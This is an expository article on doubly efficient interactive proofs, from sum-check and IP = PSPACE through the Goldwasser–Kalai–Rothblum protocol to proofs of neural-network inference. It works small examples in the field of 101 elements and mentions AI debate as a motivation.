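# Doubly efficient interactive proofs and doubly efficient AI debate

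## Interactive proofs from 1985 to 1992, and the cost of the honest prover

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a weak party, the verifier, checks a claim from a strong party it has no reason to trust, the prover. The verifier asks questions, some of them chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. Babai, Fortnow and Lund recount that two versions appeared in 1985, one from Babai and one from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. An interactive proof is doubly efficient when the verifier does far less work than the computation behind the claim would take, and an honest prover does little more work than that computation.

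Researchers in AI safety have borrowed this model to think about how people might supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and the designers hope that the side with the true answer can always win. Whether it can depends partly on the judge and partly on how much computation the honest side needs to make its case. The first interactive proofs were extremely powerful, but giving one required more computation than anyone could carry out.

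### Time, memory, circuits and oracles

Complexity theory studies how the resources a computation uses grow with the length n of its input. A computation runs in polynomial time if it takes fewer steps than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2^n. For an input of 100 bits, n³ is one million and 2^n is about 10^30, so theorists use polynomial time as a rough definition of "feasible".

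Let T be the running time of a computation and S its memory in bits, which theorists call space. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine at one moment, and a machine with S bits of memory has at most about 2^S of them. A machine that returns to an earlier configuration loops forever, so a computation that halts takes at most about 2^S steps. A halting computation of a million steps therefore needs at least about 20 bits of memory, and a small memory can support a very long computation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding who wins a board game from a given position, if the game lasts a polynomial number of moves. A program can search the tree of possible moves one line of play at a time and reuse its memory, though the search may take exponential time.

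A circuit describes a computation as a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth, D, is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how long the computation takes when gates work in parallel wherever possible. For example, a circuit can check whether 1,024 bits contain an odd number of ones using 1,023 gates. Its depth is 10 if the gates are arranged like a knockout tournament, but 1,023 if they form a single chain.

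An oracle is a black box that answers questions of a fixed kind in one step. Theorists use oracles to ask what would follow if some task took only one step. In work on AI debate, an oracle stands for human judgement or outside data, which a program can consult but not inspect.

### Honest and dishonest provers

Some claims have short written proofs. For example, a valid colouring proves that the nodes of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, and the verifier only has to check each link. The class NP consists of the problems whose positive answers have such easily checked proofs. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) point out in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that nobody knows how to give such proofs for the opposite claim, that no valid colouring exists.

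Interactive proofs add conversation and coin tosses to ordinary written proofs. The coin tosses matter more because, as Kalai (2018) explains in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, a prover that could predict the verifier's questions could write out the whole exchange in advance, and that document would be an ordinary written proof.

An example shows how coin tosses help the verifier. Suppose the prover claims that two networks differ in structure, so that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it chose. If the networks differ, a prover able to compare them always answers correctly. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy reveals nothing about the coin toss, so any prover, however powerful, has a 50% chance of answering correctly.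 Over 20 repetitions, a false claim has about a one in a million chance of passing every time.

An interactive proof is defined by two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that when the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability. Soundness means that when the claim is false, the verifier rejects with high probability whatever the prover does. Lund and colleagues require an acceptance probability above 2/3 for true claims and below 1/3 for false ones. The exact numbers hardly matter, because repeating the protocol reduces the chance of error. For example, if true claims always pass and false ones pass a third of the time, a false claim has about a one in 3.5 billion chance of passing 20 independent runs.

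Completeness concerns only the honest prover's strategy, which someone has to carry out, while soundness concerns every possible strategy, including those of cheaters with unlimited computing power. A designer can therefore look for an honest strategy that takes less computation without weakening soundness. But a protocol that resists every cheater is still useless if its honest strategy takes more computation than anyone can perform, because the verifier then never accepts any claim, true or false.

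The interactive proofs of 1985 to 1992 have statistical soundness, which means they are sound even against cheaters with unlimited computing power. A weaker kind, computational soundness, holds only against cheaters limited to polynomial time and usually rests on an unproven assumption, such as that factoring large numbers is hard.

### The sum-check protocol

Almost everything that followed builds on a protocol by Lund and colleagues that later authors call sum-check. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over exponentially many points while evaluating the polynomial at only one point.

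The polynomial g(x1, x2, x3) = x1·x2 + x3 sums to 6 over the eight ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1, because x3 equals 1 in four cases and x1·x2 equals 1 in two. The protocol does its arithmetic in a finite field, here the field of 101 elements, which are the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Results wrap round at 101, so 141 counts as 40. Because 101 is prime, division by anything except zero works as usual, and polynomials obey the rules of school algebra.

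The prover opens by claiming that the sum is 6. In the first round it leaves the first variable open, adds up over the other two, and sends the result, which is a polynomial in one variable:

g(X,0,0) + g(X,0,1) + g(X,1,0) + g(X,1,1) = 2X + 2.

The verifier can check that this polynomial is consistent with the claimed sum, but not that it is the right polynomial. Its values at X = 0 and X = 1 are 2 and 4, which add up to 6 as claimed. The verifier then picks a random element of the field, say 10, and sends it to the prover. Since 2X + 2 equals 22 at X = 10, the prover is now committed to a smaller claim, that the sum over the other two variables is 22 when the first is fixed at 10.

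The second round repeats the procedure for the second variable. The honest prover sends 20X + 1, and the verifier checks that 1 + 21 = 22. The verifier then picks another random point, say 7, where the polynomial equals 141, or 40 in this field. In the third round the prover sends X + 70. The verifier checks that 70 + 71 is also 40 in the field, picks the point 50, and gets 120, or 19. The remaining claim, g(10, 7, 50) = 19, contains no sum, so the verifier can check it directly. It computes 10·7 + 50 = 120, which is 19 in the field, and accepts.

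Suppose instead that the prover claims a sum of 7. If it sends 2X + 2, the verifier rejects immediately, because 2 + 4 is not 7. To pass this check, the prover has to send a different degree-one polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, such as 3X + 2. Here is how both conversations run if the verifier draws the same random points in each.

| Round | Random point | Honest prover sends | Value carried forward | Lying prover sends | Value carried forward |
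|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2X + 2 | 22 | 3X + 2 | 32 |
| 2 | 7 | 20X + 1 | 40 | 30X + 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 50 | X + 70 | 19 | 71X + 70 | 85 |

Each of the lying prover's messages passes its check, but by the end the prover is committed to g(10, 7, 50) = 85, and the verifier computes the value as 19.

The lying prover could have escaped detection if the verifier had made a lucky draw for it. The false polynomial 3X + 2 and the true one, 2X + 2, are different straight lines, so they meet in at most one point, which here is X = 0. If the verifier had drawn 0 in the first round, which has probability 1/101, the value carried forward would have been correct and the prover could have told the truth from then on. After any other draw, the prover enters the second round with a false claim and has to lie again, with at most a 1/101 chance of another lucky draw. Over three rounds, the probability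 of escape is at most 3/101, or about 3 per cent.

Goldreich (2018) gives the general bound in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*. For a polynomial in m variables, with degree at most d in each, over a field with |F| elements, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most m·d/|F|. As in the example, this is because two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. A larger field lowers the bound. Replacing 101 with a prime near 2^61 reduces it from 3 per cent to roughly one in 10^18 in the example, and the numbers still fit in an ordinary computer's registers.

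The verifier tests a sum over zeros and ones at points like (10, 7, 50), which do not occur in it, because a few random checks among the sum's 2^m terms would almost certainly miss a cheater who falsified only one of them. Changing a low-degree polynomial at one point, however, forces it to change at nearly every other point in the field. Error-correcting codes rely on the same principle, and *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) explains it in those terms: after encoding, a wrong record differs from the right one in most places, so checking one place at random is likely to expose the error.

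The verifier does very little work. It receives m short polynomials, adds up a few values of each, and evaluates the original polynomial at one point. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (Chiesa, Forbes and Spooner, 2017), following Meir, describes the protocol as a reduction from a claim about a sum to a claim about a single value. Until the last step, the verifier needs to know only that the polynomial has low degree. If it cannot compute the last value itself, it may be able to check that value with another protocol, and much of the later work exploits this.

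By Goldreich's count, the honest prover evaluates the polynomial at (d+1)·2^(m−i) points in round i if the sum runs over zeros and ones. In the example this makes 8 evaluations in the first round, then 4, then 2, for a total of 14, where plain addition would have taken 8. In general the honest prover does about d+1 times the work of adding up the whole sum, which is a modest increase. The prover's work becomes excessive when a modest computation is turned into a much larger sum.

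### From a computation to a sum

Sum-check works on polynomials, so other problems must first be translated into them. For logical formulas the translation is simple. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes x·y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The other connectives can be built from these. The resulting polynomial equals 1 at each satisfying assignment and 0 at the other assignments, so its sum over all assignments counts the solutions. The claim that a formula has no solution, for which nobody knows short written proofs, becomes the claim that this sum is zero. The field must be large enough that a positive count cannot equal zero in it.

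Lund and colleagues started from a different counting problem, the permanent of a matrix, which can count the ways to pair off two groups of people when only certain pairs are acceptable. Their protocol contains a technique that later protocols use repeatedly. The verifier often ends up with two claims about a polynomial's values at two points, and must reduce these to one claim to keep the number of claims from doubling at every stage. It asks the prover for the one-variable polynomial that gives the values along the line through the two points. It checks that this polynomial agrees with both claims, picks a random point on the line, and keeps only the claim about that point. If either original claim was false, the new one is also false, except with a small probability.

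According to Lund and colleagues, theorists had generally believed that interactive proofs could prove little more than written proofs can. Fortnow and Sipser had even constructed an oracle relative to which claims of the type "no solution exists" have no interactive proofs in general. Mittmann (2006), in *IP = PSPACE*, dates the breakthrough by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan to 13 December 1989 and Shamir's extension of it to 26 December. Shamir showed that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The opposite inclusion was already known, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations of an interactive proof and compute the prover's best chance of success. Together these results give the theorem IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with an interactive proof whose verifier runs in polynomial time. As Fortnow and Sipser's oracle shows,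 the theorem does not hold relative to every oracle that all parties may consult, and this becomes an obstacle again when the oracle stands for human judgement.

Shamir's own proof uses logical formulas with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Translating these formulas naively produces polynomials of enormous degree. Lund and colleagues report that Shamir used dummy variables to keep the degree down and that Shen later found a neater operator for the purpose. The idea is easier to see in Barrington and Maciel's *IP = PSPACE* (2000), which centres its proof on a randomized version of the Savitch game. In this game, one player claims that a machine gets from one configuration to another in a given number of steps, and supports the claim by naming the configuration at the halfway point.

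Let R_k(u, v) equal 1 if the machine, started in configuration u, is in configuration v after 2^k steps, and 0 if it is not. A run of 2^k steps consists of two runs of half the length that meet in some middle configuration w, so

R_k(u, v) = sum over all w of R_(k−1)(u, w) · R_(k−1)(w, v).

The machine is deterministic, so at most one w contributes, and the sum is 0 or 1 as it should be. The sum runs over all settings of the S bits of w, so sum-check applies. After S rounds, a single claim remains about the product R_(k−1)(u, r) · R_(k−1)(r, v) at a random point r. The prover states the two factors, the verifier checks that they multiply to the right value, and the straight-line trick merges the claims about the two factors into one claim about R_(k−1). The procedure then repeats with runs of half the length. After log₂ T stages, the runs are one step long. The rule for a single step has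 a short formula, so the verifier computes the last value on its own. The degree stays low because R_k has the same degree in u and in v as R_(k−1).

For a computation with 100 bits of memory and 2^20 steps, or about a million, this comes to 20 stages of some 100 rounds each, so about 2,000 short exchanges. Doubling the running time would add only one more stage. In the general form in which Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, state the theorem, the verifier's time is polynomial in the memory S and the input length n. The running time T does not appear in this bound, and T can be as large as 2^S. (The theorem is of little help with computations that use about as much memory as time, and Kalai notes that in general those have no interactive proof with a fast verifier.)

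### What the honest prover pays

The honest prover, by contrast, has to do a huge amount of work. Stating the first sum in the sketch above takes no extra work, because the real computation passes through one middle configuration, which the honest prover knows, and all the other terms are zero. But after every round the verifier replaces one more bit of w with a random field element, and a w with such entries is not a configuration of the machine. The value of R_(k−1)(w, v) at such a point in effect combines the machine's behaviour from every configuration that agrees with w in the bits not yet replaced, including those that the real computation never visits. There are two such configurations after the first round, four after the second, and 2^S after the last. From the next stage on, both endpoints have random field elements in place of bits. The randomness that catches a lying prover therefore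 also forces the honest prover to work out what the machine would have done from all of its 2^S or so configurations.

In the example, the honest prover needs on the order of 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, to prove the outcome of a computation that took 2^20, or about a million. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need some 40,000 years to do this. An ordinary processor finishes the original computation in about a millisecond, so a verifier who distrusted the answer would do better to run it again.

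The protocols of the time required even more computation than this. Kalai puts the honest prover's running time in the original works at about 2^(S²). The 2026 paper, which she co-authored, gives it as at least exponential in S·log S. The two figures are compatible, since the second is a lower bound. For S = 100, ignoring constant factors in the exponent, they come to 2^10,000 and roughly 2^660. By the same formulas, even a million-step computation that uses only 20 bits, the least memory possible, would take the prover between 2^86 and 2^400 steps. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum observe in *Delegating Computation* (2017) that the older protocols still have super-polynomial provers when scaled down to such problems.

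The strategies that the protocols prescribe take this much computation, but that doesn't prove that every honest prover must need a lot. Chiesa and colleagues add that, for polynomials in general, the partial sums in a sum-check are as hard to compute as the hardest counting problems, so a shortcut that works for every polynomial is unlikely. In 1992 it was an open question whether a shortcut existed for the particular sums that come from a short computation with little memory.

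Few people minded how long the honest prover took. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that the field was studying proofs for intractable problems, for which the honest prover has to do something infeasible anyway. In one of the two models of 1985, the prover is even named Merlin, after the magician, and has no computational limits, while the verifier is named Arthur. Researchers were interested in how much a weak verifier could learn from such a prover, and Chen and colleagues remark that the prover's running time was simply "not a parameter of interest". There is also a good mathematical reason for this attitude. If a problem really takes about 2^S steps with S bits of memory, then a prover that needs a small power of 2^S steps is only polynomially slower than the computation. The waste appears when the running time T is far below 2^S, a case that rarely comes up in a theory of hard problems.

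Cryptographers did care about provers that run in polynomial time, but in their applications the prover typically holds a secret that makes an otherwise infeasible proof easy, such as the factors of a large number it generated itself. A prover answering someone else's question has no such secret.

A few theorists asked how powerful the honest prover has to be. Lund and colleagues noted that the honest prover in their protocol only answers questions about permanents, so a program that computes permanents can serve as the prover for claims about its own output. Goldwasser and colleagues mention 1991 work by Beigel, Bellare, Feigenbaum and Goldwasser on "competitive" proof systems, in which the honest prover may use little beyond the ability to solve the problem itself. Sum-check often requires a more powerful prover. To show that a formula has no solution, the honest prover has to evaluate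 counting sums like those just mentioned, and counting solutions seems to be much harder than deciding whether any exist.

Kalai describes the typical practical use, in which a weak device gives a computation to a powerful server and needs proof that the answer is right. If proving takes exponentially longer than computing, even a powerful server cannot carry out the proof, so an honest server is no better able to convince the device than a fraudulent one. Chen and colleagues call the early systems "completely impractical" for this reason.

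The remedy is to limit the honest prover's running time in the definition. Chen and colleagues define a doubly efficient interactive proof as one in which the honest prover runs in time at most polynomial in T and the verifier runs in time significantly less than T. The verifier's limit is needed because a verifier with time T could do the computation without the prover. Soundness must still hold against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed that such proofs exist for computations with shallow circuits.

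## The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol of 2008

### The delegation problem

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum studied the delegation problem, in which a client has an untrusted server run a program that would take too long on the client's hardware, and wants to check the answer without rerunning the program.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum had two settings in mind. The first was volunteer computing, in which a project such as SETI@home splits a huge search through radio recordings into small pieces and sends them to strangers' computers. A hostile volunteer can report that a recording contains no sign of extraterrestrial life without having checked it. The usual advice was to give each piece to several volunteers and assume that most of them answer correctly. The second setting was cheap devices, such as a door sensor that may have to check the digital signature on an access card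 but lacks the time and memory for the arithmetic. The sensor passes the job to a remote computer over a connection that someone may have tampered with.

In both settings the computation is feasible, so an ordinary machine can play the prover. The paper's subtitle, "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", contrasts such a prover with the all-powerful Merlin of the older theory, using J. K. Rowling's word for people without magical powers. The honest server should need only polynomial time, and the client should need little more time than it takes to read the input.

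Others had already solved versions of this problem with weaker guarantees. Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy showed in 1991 how to encode the record of a computation as a long string so that the verifier needs to read only a few bits of it. Their method works only if the server cannot alter the string once the reading has begun, which is hard to ensure over a network. Kilian had the server commit to the string by hashing it, and Micali made the proof non-interactive, but their schemes have only computational soundness. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted soundness against any cheating server, without unproven assumptions.

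### The theorem

The protocol applies to computations written as circuits. For an input of n bits and a circuit of depth D, the 2008 theorem gives an interactive proof with these costs, where "polylog" stands for some fixed power of the logarithm:

- The honest prover runs in time polynomial in the circuit's size.
- The verifier runs in time (n + D)·polylog(size) and needs memory proportional to log(size).
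- The two parties exchange D·polylog(size) bits.

The verifier always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2, however much computing power the prover has. Repeating the protocol lowers that probability. The verifier sends only the results of its coin tosses.

The circuit must be log-space uniform, which means a program can write it out using memory proportional to the logarithm of the circuit's size. The verifier runs too briefly to read a circuit much larger than its input, so it needs a short description of the circuit.

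Goldwasser and colleagues give a weaker bound on the verifier's time in the full version of 2017, namely n·poly(D, log size). For a shallow circuit, whose depth is itself a power of log n, both bounds come to n·polylog(n). They come apart for deeper circuits. At a depth near √n, the 2008 bound is still nearly linear, while the later one is n times some power of √n and may promise no saving at all. The later bound fits the proof as written out in full, which uses polynomials of degree at least about D, so that every message gets longer as the circuit gets deeper. (Both theorems put the communication at D·polylog(size), though the abstract of the full version has the looser poly(D, log n).)

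### From one layer to the layer below

The protocol uses a circuit whose gates are arranged in layers, so that each gate takes its two inputs from the layer directly below it. Layer 0 holds the output and layer D holds the input. The honest prover evaluates the circuit once and writes down the value of every gate.

Jin describes two simple ways to check this record, both of which fail. The verifier can ask for the two values that feed the output gate, then for the four values that feed those, and so on down to the input. This exposes any lie, but the number of questions doubles at every layer. Alternatively, the verifier can follow one randomly chosen wire at each layer. This takes only about D questions, but if the prover has falsified a single gate near the bottom, the verifier finds it with probability about 1 in 2^D, or one in a million at depth 20.

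Goldwasser and colleagues keep the single path downwards, but they first encode each layer with a code called the low-degree extension, so that a lie about one gate changes nearly the whole encoding. They label the gates of a layer with strings of m symbols from a small set H, which turns the layer into a table with one value per label. Exactly one polynomial in m variables, with degree at most |H| − 1 in each variable, matches the table at every label. Its variables can range over a field much larger than H, so it also has values at points that don't label any gate. Jin calls these points virtual gates.

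The value at any point z is a weighted sum of the real gates' values,

V(z) = sum over all labels p of β(z, p) · V(p),

where the weights β(z, p) do not depend on the gates' values and are easy to compute. For example, if H is {0, 1} and a layer has two gates with values 4 and 7, then V(z) = 4·(1 − z) + 7·z, the straight line through both values.

The protocol also needs the circuit's wiring in algebraic form. Let add_i(p, a, b) equal 1 if gate p of layer i − 1 adds the values of gates a and b of layer i, and 0 if it does not. Let mult_i(p, a, b) do the same for multiplication. (Logical gates reduce to these two operations, as in the translation of formulas into polynomials.) Write V_i for the extension of layer i. For every gate p,

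V_(i−1)(p) = sum over all a, b of [ add_i(p, a, b) · (V_i(a) + V_i(b)) + mult_i(p, a, b) · V_i(a) · V_i(b) ].

Only the pair of gates that feeds p contributes to the sum. Replacing add_i and mult_i with their low-degree extensions makes the bracket a polynomial, so sum-check can verify the sum.

Each phase of the protocol starts with a claim about the value of V_(i−1) at one point. Sum-check reduces it to a claim about the polynomial in the bracket at random points a and b. To check that claim, the verifier needs the wiring functions at those points and the values V_i(a) and V_i(b). It could compute these two values only by evaluating the circuit, so the prover states them. The straight-line technique of Lund and colleagues merges the resulting two claims about layer i into one claim about the value of V_i at a random point on the line through a and b, and the next phase starts with that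 claim. After D phases, the remaining claim is about the input, which the verifier has, so it computes the value itself.

### A circuit with four inputs

With inputs 3, 1, 2 and 5, one gate adds the first two to get 4, another adds the last two to get 7, and the output gate multiplies these to get 28. All arithmetic is again in the field of 101 elements, so −12, for example, counts as 89.

Let the labels be single bits for the adders, 0 and 1, and pairs of bits for the inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The low-degree extensions of the two layers are

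V_1(y) = 3y + 4,

V_2(y1, y2) = 5·y1·y2 − y1 − 2·y2 + 3.

The output gate multiplies adder 0 by adder 1. The function (1 − a)·b equals 1 when a = 0 and b = 1, and 0 for the other three pairs of labels. So the prover's claim that the output is 28 means that (1 − a)·b·V_1(a)·V_1(b) sums to 28 over all four pairs.

Two rounds of sum-check, shown in the first two rows of the table, reduce this to the claim that the polynomial equals 2 at a = 3 and b = 6. The verifier computes the wiring factor, (1 − 3)·6 = −12, itself. The prover states that V_1(3) = 13 and V_1(6) = 22, and the verifier checks that −12·13·22 equals 2 in the field.

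To merge the two claims, the prover sends 9t + 13, the values of V_1 along the line 3 + 3t. The verifier checks that this gives 13 at t = 0 and 22 at t = 1. It then picks t = 2 at random, which leaves one claim about the adders, V_1(9) = 31.

The second phase is longer because an input's label has two bits. Adder p takes the two inputs whose labels start with p, and the matching wiring function is

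[(1 − p)·(1 − a1)·(1 − b1) + p·a1·b1] · (1 − a2) · b2.

With p = 9, fourteen of the sum's sixteen terms are zero. The other two, which belong to the real adders, add up to −8·(3 + 1) + 9·(2 + 5) = 31, as expected.

| Phase | Variable | Claimed sum | Prover sends | Random point | Value carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 28 | 80X² + 94X + 28 | 3 | 20 |
| 1 | b | 20 | 23X² + 98X | 6 | 2 |
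| 2 | a1 | 31 | 84X² + 11X + 69 | 2 | 23 |
| 2 | a2 | 23 | 95X² + 84X + 23 | 4 | 61 |
| 2 | b1 | 61 | 82X² + 96X + 93 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | b2 | 8 | 33X² + 76X | 5 | 94 |

In every row, the values of the polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum. At the end the verifier computes the wiring factor as 36, the prover states that V_2(2, 4) = 33 and V_2(3, 5) = 65, and 36·(33 + 65) is indeed 94 in the field. Along the line (2 + t, 4 + t), V_2 takes the values 5t² + 27t + 33. The verifier picks t = 3, which leaves the claim V_2(5, 7) = 58. It now uses the input for the first time. The weights of the four inputs at this point are 24, −28, −30 and 35, and

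24·3 − 28·1 − 30·2 + 35·5 = 159,

which is 58 in the field. The verifier accepts.

A server that claimed an output of 29 would have at most a 15/101 chance, or about 15 per cent, of a lucky draw over the six rounds and two merges. As before, a larger field reduces this chance.

For a circuit with three gates, the protocol takes far more work than evaluating the circuit directly. It becomes useful for larger circuits, such as one with 20 layers of 2^20 gates each, about 21 million gates in all. Each gate's label has 20 bits, so each layer takes 40 rounds and the whole protocol takes 800. The prover sends about 2,800 numbers, or roughly 23 kilobytes. Apart from evaluating the wiring functions, the verifier's only heavy task is to compute one weighted sum of the roughly one million inputs.

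### Wiring that the verifier cannot read

The verifier still has to evaluate the wiring functions at random points. In the example, each function has a short formula, but for a large circuit such a formula may be hard to find, and the verifier does not have time to go through all the gates.

Goldwasser and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They start with machines whose memory is logarithmic in n. Such a machine has polynomially many configurations, so a circuit can hold a table that records, for every pair of configurations, whether the machine can get from one to the other in one step. Squaring this table as a matrix gives the pairs at most two steps apart, squaring again gives those at most four steps apart, and so on. The wiring of this circuit is so regular that the verifier can compute its extension quickly.

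For any other log-space-uniform circuit, the verifier asks the prover for the values of the wiring functions. The prover may lie about these values, but computing them takes only logarithmic memory, so the prover can prove them correct with the protocol for small-memory machines. Jin notes that nobody knows how to do this in general for circuits generated by an arbitrary polynomial-time program.

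If a circuit has no short description, the client can evaluate the wiring functions before it has an input. The points at which it needs them depend only on its own coin tosses, so it can toss the coins in advance, spend time polynomial in the circuit's size evaluating the functions at those points, and keep a short list of the results. The client can use the list for only one proof, because a server that has already seen the points could prepare false answers to fit them.

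### Why the prover is cheap and depth is expensive

The sums now run over the labels of gates, and the honest prover knows the value of every gate because it has just run the computation. It no longer has to follow a machine from configurations that the real computation never reaches. The verifier still asks about random points that match no gate, but the answers are weighted sums of values the prover already has. In the example, no adder has the label 9, but the prover can compute V_1(9) from the values of the two real adders as −8·4 + 9·7. Goldwasser and colleagues attribute the reduction in the prover's work to proving one parallel step at a time, whereas earlier protocols turned the whole computation into a single algebraic expression.

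The drawback is that the verifier has to go through every layer of the circuit. Consider a program of T steps in which every step needs the result of the one before. Written directly as a circuit, it has a depth of at least T, so the protocol has at least T phases and the verifier saves no time over running the program itself. The protocol then saves only memory. According to the full version of the paper, every polynomial-time computation has an interactive proof of this kind in which the verifier takes polynomial time but needs only logarithmic memory. This result settled an open question in complexity theory.

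Repeated squaring can turn a long sequential computation into a shallow but larger circuit. For a machine with S bits of memory that runs for T steps, the circuit has depth about S·log T and size polynomial in 2^S. If S is a small multiple of log n, the honest prover can handle a circuit of this size. But for a computation with 100 bits of memory and about a million steps, the table of pairs of memory states alone has about 2^200 entries, far more than the prover could compute. Efficient proofs for long computations in limited memory came eight years later.

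### Faster provers

A prover that runs in time polynomial in the circuit's size may still be very slow. The full version pads every layer to the size of the whole circuit and sums over all triples of gates p, a and b. For a circuit with a million gates, each layer's sum has 10^18 terms.

Nearly all of these terms are zero at the start, because few triples of gates are wired together, so the prover can compute its sums by going through only the wires that exist. It can also reuse its work from round to round. When the verifier fixes the first bit of a label at r, the prover replaces each pair of table entries v0 and v1 that differ only in that bit with the single entry (1 − r)·v0 + r·v1. In the example, fixing the first bit at 2 turns the input table 3, 1, 2, 5 into 1, 9. The table halves in every round, so all the rounds together take about twice as much work as the first.

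Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler built the first working system based on the protocol in 2012. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, credits Thaler with the first provers that run in time linear in the circuit's size, for matrix products and regular circuits, in 2013. Libra extended this to general circuits in 2019. Linear proving time is optimal up to a constant factor. The size of that factor determines whether the proof is practical, and researchers have now measured it for neural networks.

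### Proving a neural network's output

Neural networks suit the protocol because they are wide and shallow, and most of their arithmetic consists of matrix products. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a checker can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, so a longer text need not require a deeper circuit.

Practical systems change the protocol in two ways. First, the verifier no longer has to read billions of weights for the last check. The model's owner publishes a commitment to the weights in advance, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint, and the server proves that the few values the verifier needs are consistent with it. Second, the server produces a proof without interaction, which anyone can check later. It derives each "random" point by hashing everything sent so far, which is possible because an honest verifier would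 have sent only coin tosses. Both changes rest on cryptographic assumptions, so these systems have computational soundness, while the 2008 protocol is sound unconditionally.

Solberg combines sum-check and parts of the layer-by-layer protocol with hash-based commitments. Solberg reports proving the computation of all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, on a text of 4,096 tokens. This proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Across the tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

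Checking that proof takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor, while the computation itself took about two seconds on the graphics processor, by the same figures. The client still benefits because it needs neither the graphics processor nor the weights. The computation takes roughly 2.6 × 10^14 arithmetic operations, so a core that performs 10^11 per second would need more than 40 minutes to repeat it. However, the client has to download the proof, which is about 135 megabytes.

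The computing time for these proofs has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) called such proofs impractical for production based on figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token reply would need 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs. That estimate assumes a new commitment and a separate proof for every token. In Solberg's system, one commitment works for any number of proofs, and one proof covers a whole reply. According to Solberg, the proving time per weight and token is 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's.

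Most of what remains comes from operations that are not polynomials. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports total proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for single passes over 512 tokens, across four models with between one and two billion weights. The large matrix products outside the attention mechanism take only 4 to 6 seconds, while softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, takes 56 to 64 per cent of the total. Softmax involves exponentials and division, which are hard to express with addition and multiplication gates, so provers check it against tables of precomputed values.

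The method also reduces accuracy. Language models normally compute with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can change slightly with the hardware and the order of additions. A proof needs one exact function, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This version's most likely next token matches that of the original Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3 per cent of positions in a test text. The proof applies to the whole-number version, so a provider that uses the proof has to serve that version to its customers.

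Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, go further and redesign the network so that almost everything in it is a polynomial and the layer-by-layer protocol applies directly. Their proof does not check the values supplied for the remaining non-polynomial parts, so it guarantees only that the rest of the computation is correct if those values are. They state that their experiments do not amount to end-to-end verified inference.

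A complete proof of inference shows that the committed weights produced this output from this prompt. A customer can then be sure that the provider did not switch to a smaller model or leave out part of the computation. The proof does not show whether the output is any good. Liang and colleagues state that their protocol does not guarantee "semantic model quality" or that the right model was registered in the first place. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, its provider can prove that the advice came from that model. To check the advice itself with the protocol, someone would have to write a circuit that decides whether medical advice is sound, and nobody knows how to do that.

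## Proofs for long computations in limited memory, 2016–2026

The 2008 protocol does not suit a program that runs for many steps in a modest amount of memory. If the program is written directly as a circuit, the circuit is too deep for the verifier. Repeated squaring makes the circuit shallower but too large for the prover. Is there an interactive proof for every computation with T steps and S bits of memory in which the honest prover's time is polynomial in T and the verifier's time depends mainly on S?

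The conversation and the verifier's memory cannot both be far smaller than S, the memory the computation uses. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) explain why in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, using an argument from Goldreich and Håstad. If both fit into B bits, one can search through all possible conversations, as in the easy half of the proof that IP = PSPACE, using only memory polynomial in B. A general protocol with B far below S would therefore let every program run in far less memory, which is provably impossible. No similar argument shows that the verifier's work must grow much with T, the computation's running time.

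### The 2016 theorem

For a computation that takes polynomial time and S bits of memory, and for any constant δ above zero, Reingold and colleagues constructed an interactive proof with these costs:

- The honest prover runs in polynomial time.
- The verifier runs in time n·polylog(n) + poly(S)·n^δ.
- The two parties exchange poly(S)·n^δ bits in a constant number of rounds, which grows as δ shrinks.

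As in 2008, the proof is sound against cheaters with unlimited computing power. The small number of rounds helps when the prover is a distant server, because each round requires a trip across the network. The theorem also covers programs that toss coins. The verifier sends the prover a short random string, and Nisan's generator expands it into all the coin tosses the program needs. The program's run is then deterministic, and the two parties check it as before.

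Later papers state this result in different ways. In the original, the verifier runs in almost linear time if S is at most n^σ for some small constant σ. *Overview of the doubly-efficient interactive proof systems of RRR* (Goldreich, 2017) puts the limit at n^0.499, because the 2016 authors told Goldreich that the unspecified polynomial in S is almost quadratic. The 2025 and 2026 papers allow any polynomial amount of memory and any polynomial running time for the verifier, and focus on how large T can be.

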